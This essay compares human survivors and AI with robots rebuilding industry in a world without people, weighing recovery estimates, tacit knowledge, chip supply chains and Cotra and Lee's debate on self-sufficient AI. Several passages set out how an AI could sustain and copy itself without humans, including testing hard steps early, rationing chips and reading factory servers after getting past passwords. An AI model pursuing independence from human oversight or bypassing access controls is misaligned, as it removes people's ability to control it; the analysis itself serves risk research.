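# Human survivors and robotic AI rebuilding industry: where the analogy breaks down

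## The two rebuilders and the world they start from

Researchers who study recovery from catastrophe ask how survivors of a global disaster could restore farming, industry and advanced technology. In the usual thought experiment, most people are gone but most of what they built still stands, and the few survivors have to get the machines running again. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed this thought experiment, replacing the survivors with AI systems and robots. They ask whether such systems could keep themselves going and rebuild the industry that makes them in a world without people. The comparison assumes that people are absent, whatever the reason.

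### Where the comparison comes from

Much of the thinking about human recovery goes back to a popular book, *The Knowledge* (2015), in which the astrobiologist and science writer Lewis Dartnell asked whether a reader starting from absolute basics could make an engine, build a microscope or get metal out of rock. He describes knowledge as collective, scattered across a population of specialists, and says that most people use even simple technology without knowing why it works.

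In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global problems, he warned that the price of ordinary goods can mislead anyone trying to rebuild. A 99p supermarket item looks easy to make, but it is that cheap only because of an enormous, unseen industrial base. Listing its components, the tools that make them and the raw materials soon leads to millions of parts. Making those parts depends on a division of labour, in which each worker does one narrow task and relies on strangers for the rest. If most of the workers were gone, the machines would remain but the division of labour that ran them would not.

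Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery under Dartnell's supervision, described the problem in economic terms. Growth needs natural capital (resources), physical capital (the things people make from them) and human capital (people and their skills, knowledge and institutions). A catastrophe can destroy a far larger share of the human capital than of the physical. Survivors would have screws, plastic and vehicles to use, and engines, generators and books to learn from, none of which early humans had. She estimated that recovery could take from a century to tens of thousands of years. She published the work as an unfinished draft and warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

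There is little experimental evidence on this. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, a philanthropic body called the Future Fund hoped to support "civilizational recovery drills", in which people would try to rebuild key industrial technology with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. Dartnell had tried to sell a television series on much the same premise, with engineers and scientists spending a year on a desert island with some basic tools, but nobody had made it. So writers on AI are borrowing a model based mostly on history and engineering judgement.

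They borrow it because AI depends on people in much the way that people depend on one another. AI Impacts, a research group, listed the ways it does. AI systems draw electricity from a grid that people run, and somebody has to manufacture replacements for the grid's countless breakable parts. The chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps spread around the world and a few key firms at each. An AI that lost its human workforce would lose this support unless it could take over the work.

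### What counts as success

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them. That infrastructure consists of the chips the systems run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that can build and maintain those industries. The set is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human died.

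Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on what people have already deployed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run and repair power stations by operating robots, but people still did that work. If the people vanished, the AI might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time to save the grid it runs on, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out. She counts this dependence on deployment in the definition's favour, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as the technology allows. A reader who doubts that could accept her view of AI's abilities and still expect self-sufficient AI much later than she does.

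Her definition describes the furthest endpoint, and a rebuilder could make some progress towards it and then stop. It helps to distinguish three endpoints. The nearest is staying running, which means the existing workers keep working with the help of whatever spares the old economy left behind. This requires food, clean water and health for people, and power, cooling and repair for AI.

Replacing every part that wears out after the spares are gone is much harder than keeping machines running while they last. A useful measure here is closure, the degree to which a production system can make every part, material and tool it needs to reproduce itself. A group can keep running for years with very little closure, but replacing everything requires complete closure, since one missing bearing or chemical can stop the machine that makes the others. Cotra treats repair and eventual replacement as a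 single battle against decay. That is fair as a description of the physics, but the distinction matters because a rebuilder with a full warehouse may seem to be running well even though it will stop once its stock runs out.

The last finish line is growth, measured by doubling time, which is how long a population of workers, human or robotic, takes to double. Cotra points out that AI systems, unlike people, could at first grow their population by rewriting themselves to run more efficiently, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. She expects those savings to run out, after which growth would require mines, chip factories, buildings and power plants.

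### The reference case

For a fair comparison, the reference case puts both rebuilders in the same world with the same number of bodies. One rebuilder is a group of 10,000 adult survivors with libraries. The other is AI with 10,000 general-purpose robots, which are designed for many different physical tasks, unlike a single-task machine such as a welding arm. Both start among intact but idle buildings, machines and goods. The leftover stock is the machines, parts, materials and goods that remain usable after the old economy stops. The reference case includes this stock. Dartnell mostly set such a stock aside because he wanted to show readers how to make things from scratch, though he granted that survivors could copy the pistons and cranks of abandoned cars.

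The figure of 10,000 robots echoes a 2024 online exchange about whether a mind in a computer could last more than a few years with that many robots at its command. That many robots could plausibly exist, but they would be a very small workforce. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, Cotra put current production of humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. The two disagreed about nearly everything to do with timing, but both thought that thousands of bodies would be too few. Cotra supposed that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions, and guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Lee thought that even an AI with obedient humans to direct would need tens of millions of them, partly because the work is spread across many places, such as a mine in Chile, and somebody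 has to be at each one.

If those guesses are roughly right, neither side of the reference case could restart the whole old economy at once. Each would have to choose a small part of it to restart, rely on the leftover stock, and expand from there. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the leftover stock and the doubling time.

The same number of human and robot bodies can supply different amounts of labour and thought. Each person has one mind, which cannot be separated from their body. What an AI has learned is stored in its model weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, which a computer can copy like any other file. To use the weights, the AI needs AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. It can also act by teleoperation, controlling robots' bodies from computers located elsewhere. The chips, memory, power supply and cooling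 on which the AI runs make up its compute substrate. So 10,000 robots might be controlled by one mind or a great many, depending on how many chips are working. The AI must maintain both its robots and its compute substrate, while the survivors have only their bodies to maintain. If the compute substrate fails, every robot that depends on it stops at the same moment, even if the robot itself is undamaged.

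The case makes one large assumption in the AI's favour, which is that the AI can plan the work. It can decide what to salvage first and which factory to restart, and change course when a plan fails. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly did not yet have the very broad and extreme capabilities they would need to survive without people. The reference case grants the planning part of those capabilities because the comparison would otherwise end before reaching hands, power or chips. Every conclusion therefore describes what would follow if such an AI existed. The case makes no similarly generous assumption about the robots' bodies.

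### The argument by analogy

An argument by analogy cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) adds that such conclusions are generally not certain, and that the support for them may be strong or weak. Here the argument is that human survivors and AI with robots would start with the same leftover stock and the same broken division of labour, so their recoveries should be alike in both chance of success and speed.

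Lee's version points to a slow recovery. He imagined everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks stayed. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something specific about a particular machine, such as the settings that prevent a particular fault. AI systems might be in the same position. But the comparison can also support optimism. If a resourceful engineer could run a computer from a rooftop solar panel and some car batteries, an equally resourceful AI with a robot should manage it too.

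Lee's thought experiment is less severe than the reference case in one respect, since it removes a single industry and leaves billions of people and every other industry in place. If those people would need decades to rebuild it, 10,000 people in an idle world would need longer. It is less clear whether the AI would also need longer. Cotra accepted the analogy's starting point but replied that the AI might differ from Lee's bystanders, who have had no training in the industry. Companies might already have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese workers' know-how, because automating those jobs is profitable, and a sufficiently general AI might work out the rest through reading and trial and error.

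A test of the analogy has to look for differences of this kind. Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that the inferences an analogy suggests must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what is already known about the new case and, where the reasoner has a goal, should be relevant to it. Gentner also notes that once a reasoner has lined up two cases, differences between things that play the same role in both tend to stand out. Food does for a survivor roughly what electricity does for a robot, so the difference between them is easy to notice.

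A difference between human survivors and robotic AI breaks the analogy only if it changes how fast industry recovers or how likely it is to recover. People get bored and robots presumably do not, but this matters only if boredom reduces the hours people work. A difference may also matter for one recovery goal but not for another. For example, good spare parts help a rebuilder keep running for a long time but do little to help it learn how to make them.

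### The claimed differences

Writers on the subject have proposed several differences, and at this stage each is a claim to test.

One argument is that an AI keeps its knowledge. A human population loses a specialist's skill when the last specialist dies, whereas model weights survive as long as somebody stores a copy. But stored weights preserve only what the model learned, so the argument is most persuasive for explicit knowledge, which people have written down or recorded. Tacit knowledge is unwritten know-how that people usually learn by practicing beside someone skilled. Rodriguez doubted that survivors could easily get the tacit side of medicine or science from books. Similarly, AI Impacts said that much of the knowledge about chips is in engineers' minds and is passed on through apprenticeship.

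AI also needs no food, whereas survivors have to farm before many of them can specialise in anything else. But robots need maintenance, so the fair comparison is between upkeep burdens, meaning the share of available labour that goes into keeping the workers themselves going.

The remaining claims count against AI. Lee argued that current robot hands are far less dexterous than human hands, which have many touch sensors and very fine control of force. Cotra suspects that the robots' bodies are less of a bottleneck than the software that drives them. In the reference case, that would help the AI only if the ability that lets it plan also lets it control a hand.

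Lee's other physical worry was that AI runs on fragile hardware. He contrasted a robot that goes back to the factory each week for a worn-out elbow motor with a human body, which works for decades and heals its own cuts. In the reference case, the robots have no factory to go back to unless they have restarted one.

The last claim is that AI cannot pass on physical skill. AI Impacts observed that most people find particular manual skills hard to learn even though their hands are capable of them, so a robot with perfect hands would not automatically know how to use them. People overcome this by teaching one another. A robot's skill is stored in its robot policy, the trained program that turns sensor readings into movements, which a computer can copy in moments. The claim must then be that the copy would not work well enough in a different body or on a different job.

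## How long human recovery is estimated to take

Judging whether AI would rebuild faster or slower than people requires an estimate of how long people would take. Few researchers have given one, and they do not always mean the same thing by recovery. The online essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that writers on catastrophe rarely define the word and share no standard definition. It proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains roughly the level of technology at which it could cause its own collapse.

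Rodriguez wrote of regaining current levels of technology, but readers of her draft disagreed about what she was measuring. One assumed she meant something like the world of 1945. Another asked whether she meant today's income per person, or just a stable society that was making progress again. The choice matters for a comparison with AI because a world restored to 1945 would have steel, aircraft and nuclear weapons but no transistors.

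### Rodriguez's estimate

Rodriguez started from a severe setback in which the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return within years if the climate was suitable, since several regions took it up independently after the last glacial period. The return of industry is harder to estimate because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think a growing market was enough to cause it, and that the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China could have industrialized first. Others think it also required abundant natural resources, or a rare combination of resources, institutions and culture. To be cautious, Rodriguez assumed the combination was rare and asked how long people might wait for it to recur.

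She modelled the wait with an exponential distribution, which gives industrialisation the same chance of starting in any year. If half of all re-run histories would have industrialised by the time ours did, the average wait between farming and industry is about 10,000 years, with a 90% interval of 500 to 30,000. If only one in ten would have done so, meaning that ours industrialised unusually early, the average rises to about 90,000 years, with an interval of 4,400 to 280,000.

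She then guessed a multiplier for how much faster or slower things would go after a collapse. A multiplier of 2 halves the time, and 0.5 doubles it.

| What differs from the first time | Low multiplier | High multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover goods, set against depleted resources | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
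| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.72 | 90 |

In a footnote to her draft, Rodriguez says she added the multipliers, but only multiplying them gives her stated speed-up of 3 to 90 times. Her best-case guess divides the 10,000-year wait by 90 and by 2.72, which gives about 110 and 3,700 years. Her pessimistic guess divides the 90,000-year wait by the same two numbers, which gives 1,000 and about 33,000 years. Rounded, these are her published ranges of 100–3,700 and 1,000–33,000 years.

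Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because they allow for doubt about the speed-up but treat each average wait as exact. Pairing the shortest wait in her best-case interval with the greatest speed-up gives about 6 years, and pairing the longest wait with the smallest speed-up gives about 11,000 years. Those extremes are unlikely, but a range that included both kinds of doubt would be much wider than hers.

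Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, norms and values. Without that factor, the combined multiplier would range from about 0.5 to 9, so at the low end survivors would take nearly twice as long as their ancestors did. Rodriguez called her view of institutions very speculative, and supported her multiplier for them mainly by asking how much faster people would have got through the Middle Ages if they had applied the scientific method. This multiplier is hard to apply to AI, because AI systems might have little use for property rights or law courts but would presumably keep the scientific method, which she counted under the same heading.

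### Jehn's three stages

In *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), Florian Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years. He divided the path into three stages, looked for evidence of how long each had taken, and added the results: about 2,000 years to reach settled farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state such as medieval England, and 500 to reach the world of today. Drawing random values for each stage gave him a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years.

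For the move to farming, Jehn relied partly on a study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates from archaeological remains to track populations over the last 30,000 years. More people leave more remains, so a dip in the number of dates suggests a dip in population. Most dips lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. This is weak evidence for how long it takes to develop farming, because a population can recover from a dip without having to invent it. Jehn's other source, a literature review by Zeder, is more relevant. Zeder concluded that farming in the Near East took around 2,000 years to go from early attempts to an established way of life. But that is a single region, and the data are sparse.

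The evidence for the second stage is better. Wand and Hoyer used Seshat, a large database of past societies, to chart how social complexity rose in 23 regions. An S-shaped curve fitted the data best, and growth typically took around 2,500 years. Some of these societies, such as those in China and the Americas, developed independently, which makes the pattern more convincing. But the curve describes how long the rise took in places where it happened, and a society might not rise at all after a collapse.

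Jehn found no specific study of the final stage, which matters most for rebuilding industry, so he estimated its length from a chart of the share of workers employed in farming since 1300. Pre-industrial societies typically had 50% to 80% of their people in farming. The share began to slip around 1500 and fell steeply after 1800, so he counted 300 years of slow build-up and 200 of rapid change. The farming share is a reasonable sign that an economy is industrialising, but it doesn't show how much of those 500 years went into building things and how much into discovering how to build them.

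He acknowledged that no single society ever followed the whole path at these speeds, and that the figures assume a favourable climate and do not measure how likely each stage is. He thought a return to pre-industrial life was fairly likely, but was unsure about any recovery beyond that.

The two estimates are closer on industry than their totals suggest. Jehn's last two stages take 3,000 years together, while Rodriguez allowed 10,000 for the same stretch before any speed-up. Jehn did not adjust his figures for what survivors would inherit. Applying Rodriguez's multipliers to his 3,000 years would give about 33 to 1,100 years. The choice of historical baseline affects the estimate about as much as anything known about the collapse.

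### What survivors inherit and what earlier generations used up

Dartnell's work is more useful on how survivors would rebuild than on how long it would take. He told 80,000 Hours that people have moved metal rather than consumed it. A thousand years after a collapse, survivors could smelt the corroded frame of a skyscraper as a very rich ore, using the methods of smiths in the 1600s.

Some leftovers also save years of development. Rodriguez points out that the first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, and that machinists need accurate screws to make other accurate parts. A survivor who salvages one long lead screw, the threaded rod that guides the cutting tool on a lathe, can use it to make many more. Rodriguez also mentions a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

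Written knowledge saves time in a similar way, by showing people what is worth trying. Dartnell's favourite example is germ theory. He made glass from sand, seashells and soda ash over a weekend, and argued that the Romans could have built a microscope if somebody had told them what to do. But he doubted that ordinary libraries would serve survivors well, because books tend to explain how an industry works now, whereas somebody starting from nothing needs to know which simple tool to make first and which slightly better tool it can then make. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a study that models repeated collapse and recovery, also raises the possibility that later societies would be unable to interpret the knowledge stores left for them, or would need a long time to do so.

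Even with good instructions, rebuilding takes a great deal of work. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* recounts how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore and making the plastic himself. Although he could draw on the whole modern economy, the toaster worked for only thirty seconds.

The main disadvantage for survivors is depleted fuel. Much of industry consists of heating things, and fossil fuels supply most of the heat for smelting metal, making glass and roasting the ingredients of cement. Dartnell thought that survivors would struggle to extract much oil, because earlier generations had taken the easy deposits. He was less worried about coal, since plenty remains close enough to the surface for open-cast mining. According to Rodriguez, one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million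 tons of coal in 2018, roughly double the output of all Great Britain in 1850.

Others are more worried. Jehn suspects that much of the easily reached coal is gone. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, says that without accessible coal, 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise. MacAskill treats this as one reason to stop burning fossil fuels now. In a review of the book, Clover (2022) thought many readers would find that reason absurd, or at least too abstract. The disagreement over accessible coal is partly about place and date, because an open-cast mine is little help to survivors who live on another continent or who need it after another two centuries of mining.

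If coal ran short, charcoal could replace some of it. Brazil already smelts part of its steel with charcoal, and forests would spread over abandoned farmland within a decade or two. But a growing population would later want that land back for food, as happened in Elizabethan England. In an essay quoted by Long Now, Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels and answered, "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". His best option was to use wood for heat and renewables for electricity, which would work only for a fairly small population.

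He also doubted that a recovering society could skip straight to solar power. Solar panels are simple to use, but they contain silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, and making it takes plenty of energy and advanced industry. People could manage for a long time with windmills, water wheels and steam engines driven by mirrors that concentrate sunlight. An AI could get electricity from the same machines, but it could not run for long without chips made of very pure silicon, which a human society would produce only late in its recovery.

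Both sides of the reference case would inherit the same scrap and depleted mines. With only 10,000 bodies each, neither would soon run short of metal, and both could use existing solar panels until the panels failed. Depletion becomes a serious problem only as a rebuilder grows or its leftover stock wears out.

### Whose recovery the figures describe

The long estimates are mostly about people who have forgotten how industry works. Jehn's calculation begins with hunter-gatherers, and Rodriguez was concerned with what happens after everyone who saw modern systems running has died. Her average of 10,000 years is an estimate of how long the conditions for an industrial revolution might take to arise. Survivors who know what a steam engine is and have one in a nearby museum would not have to wait for those conditions in the same way.

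Several commenters on Rodriguez's draft made this objection. One argued that past societies were slowed mainly by having to invent each technology, and hardly at all by having to build up the tools and resources for the next stage. With diagrams and surviving machines to copy, this commenter thought, even people who had fallen back to hunting and gathering could restore industrial society in about 200 years. Another expected most early twentieth-century technology to return within ten years, though not the ability to make computers. A third called the ten-year figure incredibly optimistic, given how much cheap fuel and phosphate rock had been used up. These are quick guesses in a comment thread, and less work went into them than into the estimates they criticise. But the objection to the baseline is sound, and it makes her multiplier of 1.1 to 2 for surviving knowledge look small.

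This applies especially to AI, which would keep its knowledge for as long as its weights and computers survived, and so would have no reason to repeat the thousands of years between the first farms and the first factories. The same is true of the 10,000 survivors for as long as they can preserve their skills, which is hard in a small population. The long estimates therefore assume an earlier starting point than either group has in the reference case.

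A recovery lasting several thousand years is slow, but it is possible only because people can survive without industry. A human society that fails to restart its factories can go back to farming, or even foraging, and its descendants can try again a thousand years later. An AI depends on working chips, so if its last ones fail, it cannot try again unless something else switches it back on. It could not take several thousand years to recover unless it had already learned to replace its own hardware.

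### Two closer comparisons

According to Jehn, the share of China's workforce in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in 50 years because China could use technology and knowledge from countries that had industrialised earlier. That is a tenth of the 500 years he allowed for the first transition from pre-industrial to industrial society. One of Rodriguez's commenters also suggested that countries that had caught up like this were a better baseline than the whole of history.

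Jehn did not think survivors could count on the same speed, since no industrial nations would be left to help them. This seems partly right for the reference case. Both rebuilders would have the written knowledge and many of the finished machines that a developing country has to buy, but they would lack foreign engineers to train them, suppliers to send missing parts and customers to pay for what they made. China also had hundreds of millions of workers, and it already had railways and steelworks when its farming share began to fall. Fifty years is some evidence of how much time borrowed knowledge can save, but it is not a forecast for 10,000 workers on their own.

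Germany and Japan were in the opposite position after 1945. Bombing had wrecked many of their factories, railways and houses, but most of their surviving engineers, machinists and managers still had their skills. By the 1960s West Germany and Japan were again among the world's largest industrial economies. Hiroshima is a smaller example of the early stage of recovery. A Happier World reports that the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings, yet within days a bank had reopened, some trains were running and the water pumps were working. The city regained its former population within a decade. However, population is only a rough guide to industrial recovery. Hiroshima could also draw on the rest of Japan, and both countries had American aid and foreign trade.

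In the AI case, the factories are still standing but the people who ran them are gone. The post-war recoveries suggest that skilled people with outside help can replace lost machines fairly quickly, but they are not evidence that machines and manuals can make up for the loss of skilled people. An AI's skill would fall somewhere between that of the German engineers and that of a stranger with their manuals, depending on how much of the engineers' know-how was in its training data.

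## What AI knows and what was never written down

Industrial knowledge is of three kinds, and an AI would keep only the first once the workers had gone. This is explicit knowledge, which would survive in archives and in the AI's model weights. The second kind would be lost with the workers, but a rebuilder could work it out again by experiment. The third is tacit knowledge that a newcomer could have learned only from the workers themselves. Both rebuilders would lose this, except that the human survivors would keep whatever their own members know. The comparison depends largely on how much of the unwritten knowledge experiments would recover, which is hard to tell in advance.

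### Archives and model weights

An archive holds exact documents, such as manuals, patents and engineering drawings, which an AI can search in seconds. Model weights let an AI apply what it learned from such documents to new problems, but it sometimes gets the details wrong. Both the archive and the weights need working storage, and drives fail, though an AI could easily keep copies in many places. The survivors' libraries need no electricity, but 10,000 people busy growing food can read only a small part of them.

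The reference case also includes a great deal of writing that no library holds. An idle factory would still have its maintenance logs, machine settings and internal emails on its own servers. Companies keep most of this private, so an AI is unlikely to have trained on it. But if it restarted the servers and got past the passwords, it could read years of records in a day or so. Survivors could read the same files, but much more slowly.

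How well a model uses explicit knowledge depends partly on how much people have written about the subject. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests on atomic layer deposition, which chip makers use to build very thin films by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn. In one test, nine language models had to write commands for a deposition machine. When the request named the chemicals, the models averaged 0.96 out of 1. When it named only the film and the model had to choose the chemicals, the average fell to 0.82. The best model still scored 0.96, but the models as a group did worse on processes that appear less often in the literature and on those with counterintuitive chemistry. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes and may be better at guessing what nobody published, but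 they cannot recall it.

### What makes knowledge tacit

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi first proposed the idea of tacit knowledge, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000). Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has done much of the research on it in real laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* (Collins and Evans) defines it as knowledge that scientists do not articulate and can gain only through social interaction. Some of it is bodily, such as the skill needed to build or adjust equipment.

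Even very abstract knowledge has a tacit part. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) gives the example of a pupil who can solve equations and also knows that *x* usually means the same thing in chalk as in print, although no teacher sets aside a lesson for it. Language models have picked up a good deal of this kind of knowledge, since they use symbols correctly although no one gave them the full rules. They learned it from a huge number of written examples, but a worker's feel for a tight bolt or a failing pump leaves few such examples.

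Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" loosely. Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, found eight different uses of it in empirical studies, some of which covered knowledge that people held explicitly. If tacit knowledge is something people can gain only through contact with others who have it, then by definition an AI alone could never acquire any, whatever the evidence. The looser meaning, know-how that people use but have not written down, leaves open whether a newcomer could rediscover it.

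### Copying a laser from papers

The best-known evidence comes from the 1974 study, in which Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. Its parts cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built one could assemble the simpler version in a few days.

Nobody he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Even then, they often failed at first and had to go back with more questions. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work. They could not find out why and gave up.

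Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge on purpose. Their laboratories competed with one another, and they would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing more. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article gives enough detail to prove that the authors succeeded, but never enough for a reader to repeat the work. An AI might recover some of these details from a laboratory's private files.

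Other details were missing because the people with working lasers did not know that they mattered, so no archive would have included them. One design depended on the inductance of a transformer, an electrical property that everyone had thought insignificant, and an outside expert noticed it only because he had seen similar devices before.

Written instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A team that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An AI that had read only the equations might have spent months restoring a precision machine shop it didn't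 need.

The study does not show that building from documents is impossible. It covers a few laboratories and one device, and Collins acknowledged that somebody could always reinvent the laser. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in making the more advanced version. Those teams already knew a lot about lasers, so their speed is better evidence of what skilled people can rediscover than of what a beginner can. Later articles were also far more detailed, with scale drawings and lists of part numbers. But when an American laboratory set out to follow one of these, it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, which neither rebuilder in the reference case could do.

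Sometimes rediscovery takes much longer. Russian physicists measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and got results that Western laboratories could not match for about twenty years. Collins blames the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge. An editorial in Nature describes one of the tricks, a film of grease on the fine fibres that held the crystal. This could have been explained in one sentence if anyone had thought to write it down.

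### Whether a technology can disappear

Those laboratories could at least ask people who had succeeded. If nobody who had done the work was left, a technology might be lost even though its documents survived. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that this could happen to nuclear weapons, because tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. If design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, the weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. To get them back, a later generation would have to do something closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

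The qualification matters because later designers would know that such weapons were possible and roughly how they worked. People recalling their own careers also have some reason to stress how hard they would be to replace. But the argument also applies to ordinary industry, and it doesn't require a catastrophe. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on testing could erode the knowledge even while the weapons still existed.

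Human survivors would face this problem from the first day. A machinist who spends ten years farming will lose some of their skill long before they die. An AI's weights do not lose skills through lack of use, which is an advantage, but only for skills the AI had learned.

The survivors' own skills would cover common trades better than rare specialities. Suppose one in 600,000 of the world's roughly six billion adults survived, chosen at random. A trade with six million members would have about ten left, enough to do the work and train others. A speciality with 6,000 members would have about a 1% chance of having even one. So the survivors would probably include welders, nurses and electricians, but almost certainly nobody who knew how to keep a particular chip-making machine running.

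This suggests that the human advantage in tacit knowledge is largest early on, when most of the work is in common trades such as repairing pumps and wiring, and shrinks as the work becomes more specialised. At the most advanced stages, both sides would start with little more than documents, unless the AI had learned the work before people disappeared.

### The missing chip workers

Lee's thought experiment, in which restarting the chip factories without their workers might take decades, is about one of those advanced stages. The machine settings he gave as an example of lost knowledge may be among the easier things to recover, since they are numbers that the idle machines' control software would probably still hold. It would be harder to know what to do when the usual settings stopped working.

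Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and still need people largely to fix machines. He also wonders whether the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America is the main thing holding back new factories there. AI Impacts similarly noted that other organisations have struggled to copy this local expertise. If companies struggle while the experts are alive and can train their replacements, a rebuilder without the experts should expect more trouble. The comparison is inexact because companies also have to recruit and train thousands of people, whereas an AI could learn a job once and copy what it had learned.

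Cotra first replied to Lee that companies might already have trained AI systems on this know-how with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeds. If that happened, much of this tacit knowledge would be in the systems' weights before people disappeared, and Lee's thought experiment would no longer describe the AI's position. But the training would have to cover the whole supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chip production depends on many suppliers whose work companies have less incentive to automate. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to fill most of those gaps, much as general language models took over many kinds of desk work at about the same time.

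Knowledge of repairs may be harder to acquire. If Lee is right that people remain in chip factories mainly to deal with problems, the AI would need to have trained on faults. But a serious fault may happen only once in several years. Simulated faults would help, but only with problems somebody had thought to simulate. Human technicians also see few examples, and they cope by reasoning from what they know about the machine and sometimes by calling its manufacturer.

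Her other reply was that the AI would learn a new task by trial and error, doing it badly at first and then improving. The banister rail is an encouraging example, because it shows that trying a task can reveal it to be easier than the instructions implied, but the sapphire is less encouraging. Physical trials also take time. Making a chip takes months, so an AI that plans a thousand times faster than an engineer may still wait months to learn whether a change worked. It can run many trials at once only if it has enough machines, materials and robot bodies, and every failed trial uses up leftover stock.

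AI Impacts made a related argument that an AI could not be sure of rebuilding its own supply chain without testing that it could do every step, and that relying on untested skills would mean risking its future. That argument is about whether an AI would choose to be without people, which the reference case leaves aside, but untested skills also matter for the timetable. An AI would discover that it lacked an untested skill only when it first tried to use it, and by then the spare chips might be running out.

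A commenter replied that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never really considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The comment does not list any, but some are easy to think of. An AI could practise the hardest steps first, while it still had plenty of working chips. It could also run fewer copies of itself to make those chips last, or use older, simpler ones. These measures would not supply the missing know-how, but they would give the AI more time to find it. The essay's argument is therefore strong if the AI assumes its skills will work, but early testing would weaken it.

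### Advice without practised hands

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how far an AI's explicit knowledge can replace practice. In this randomised trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading language models of the time. Neither group had a human teacher.

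The models made no measurable difference to the main result. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence.

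The people with AI did tend to get further through the tasks before getting stuck, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some practical skills better than text does. This matters for Cotra's hope for AI training because it suggests that recordings of people at work would be more useful than additional manuals.

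The trial also suggests that it is hard to guess which tasks depend on tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected one task to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, but novices succeeded much more often than expected, even without AI. Other tasks were harder than expert advisers and pilot tests had indicated. If experts misjudge tasks in their own field, guesses about a whole chip factory deserve even less confidence.

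The trial cannot show whether an AI with robots, as in the reference case, could do such work. The novices used their own hands, so the trial did not test whether a robot could make the same movements. The AI also had to rely on the novices for information about the experiment. Some did not know what to ask or could not recognise a wrong answer, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture. An AI working through its own cameras would not depend on a beginner's description. The newest models used also came out during the trial, in August 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

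The group without AI may tell us more about the human survivors. These were motivated adults with an enormous library and a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and about one in fifteen completed the core sequence in eight weeks of half-days. Among 10,000 people, even a low success rate means that some will succeed, and they can teach the rest. But the novices had videos to learn from, and other people supplied their food, materials and electricity.

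### Learning again by experiment

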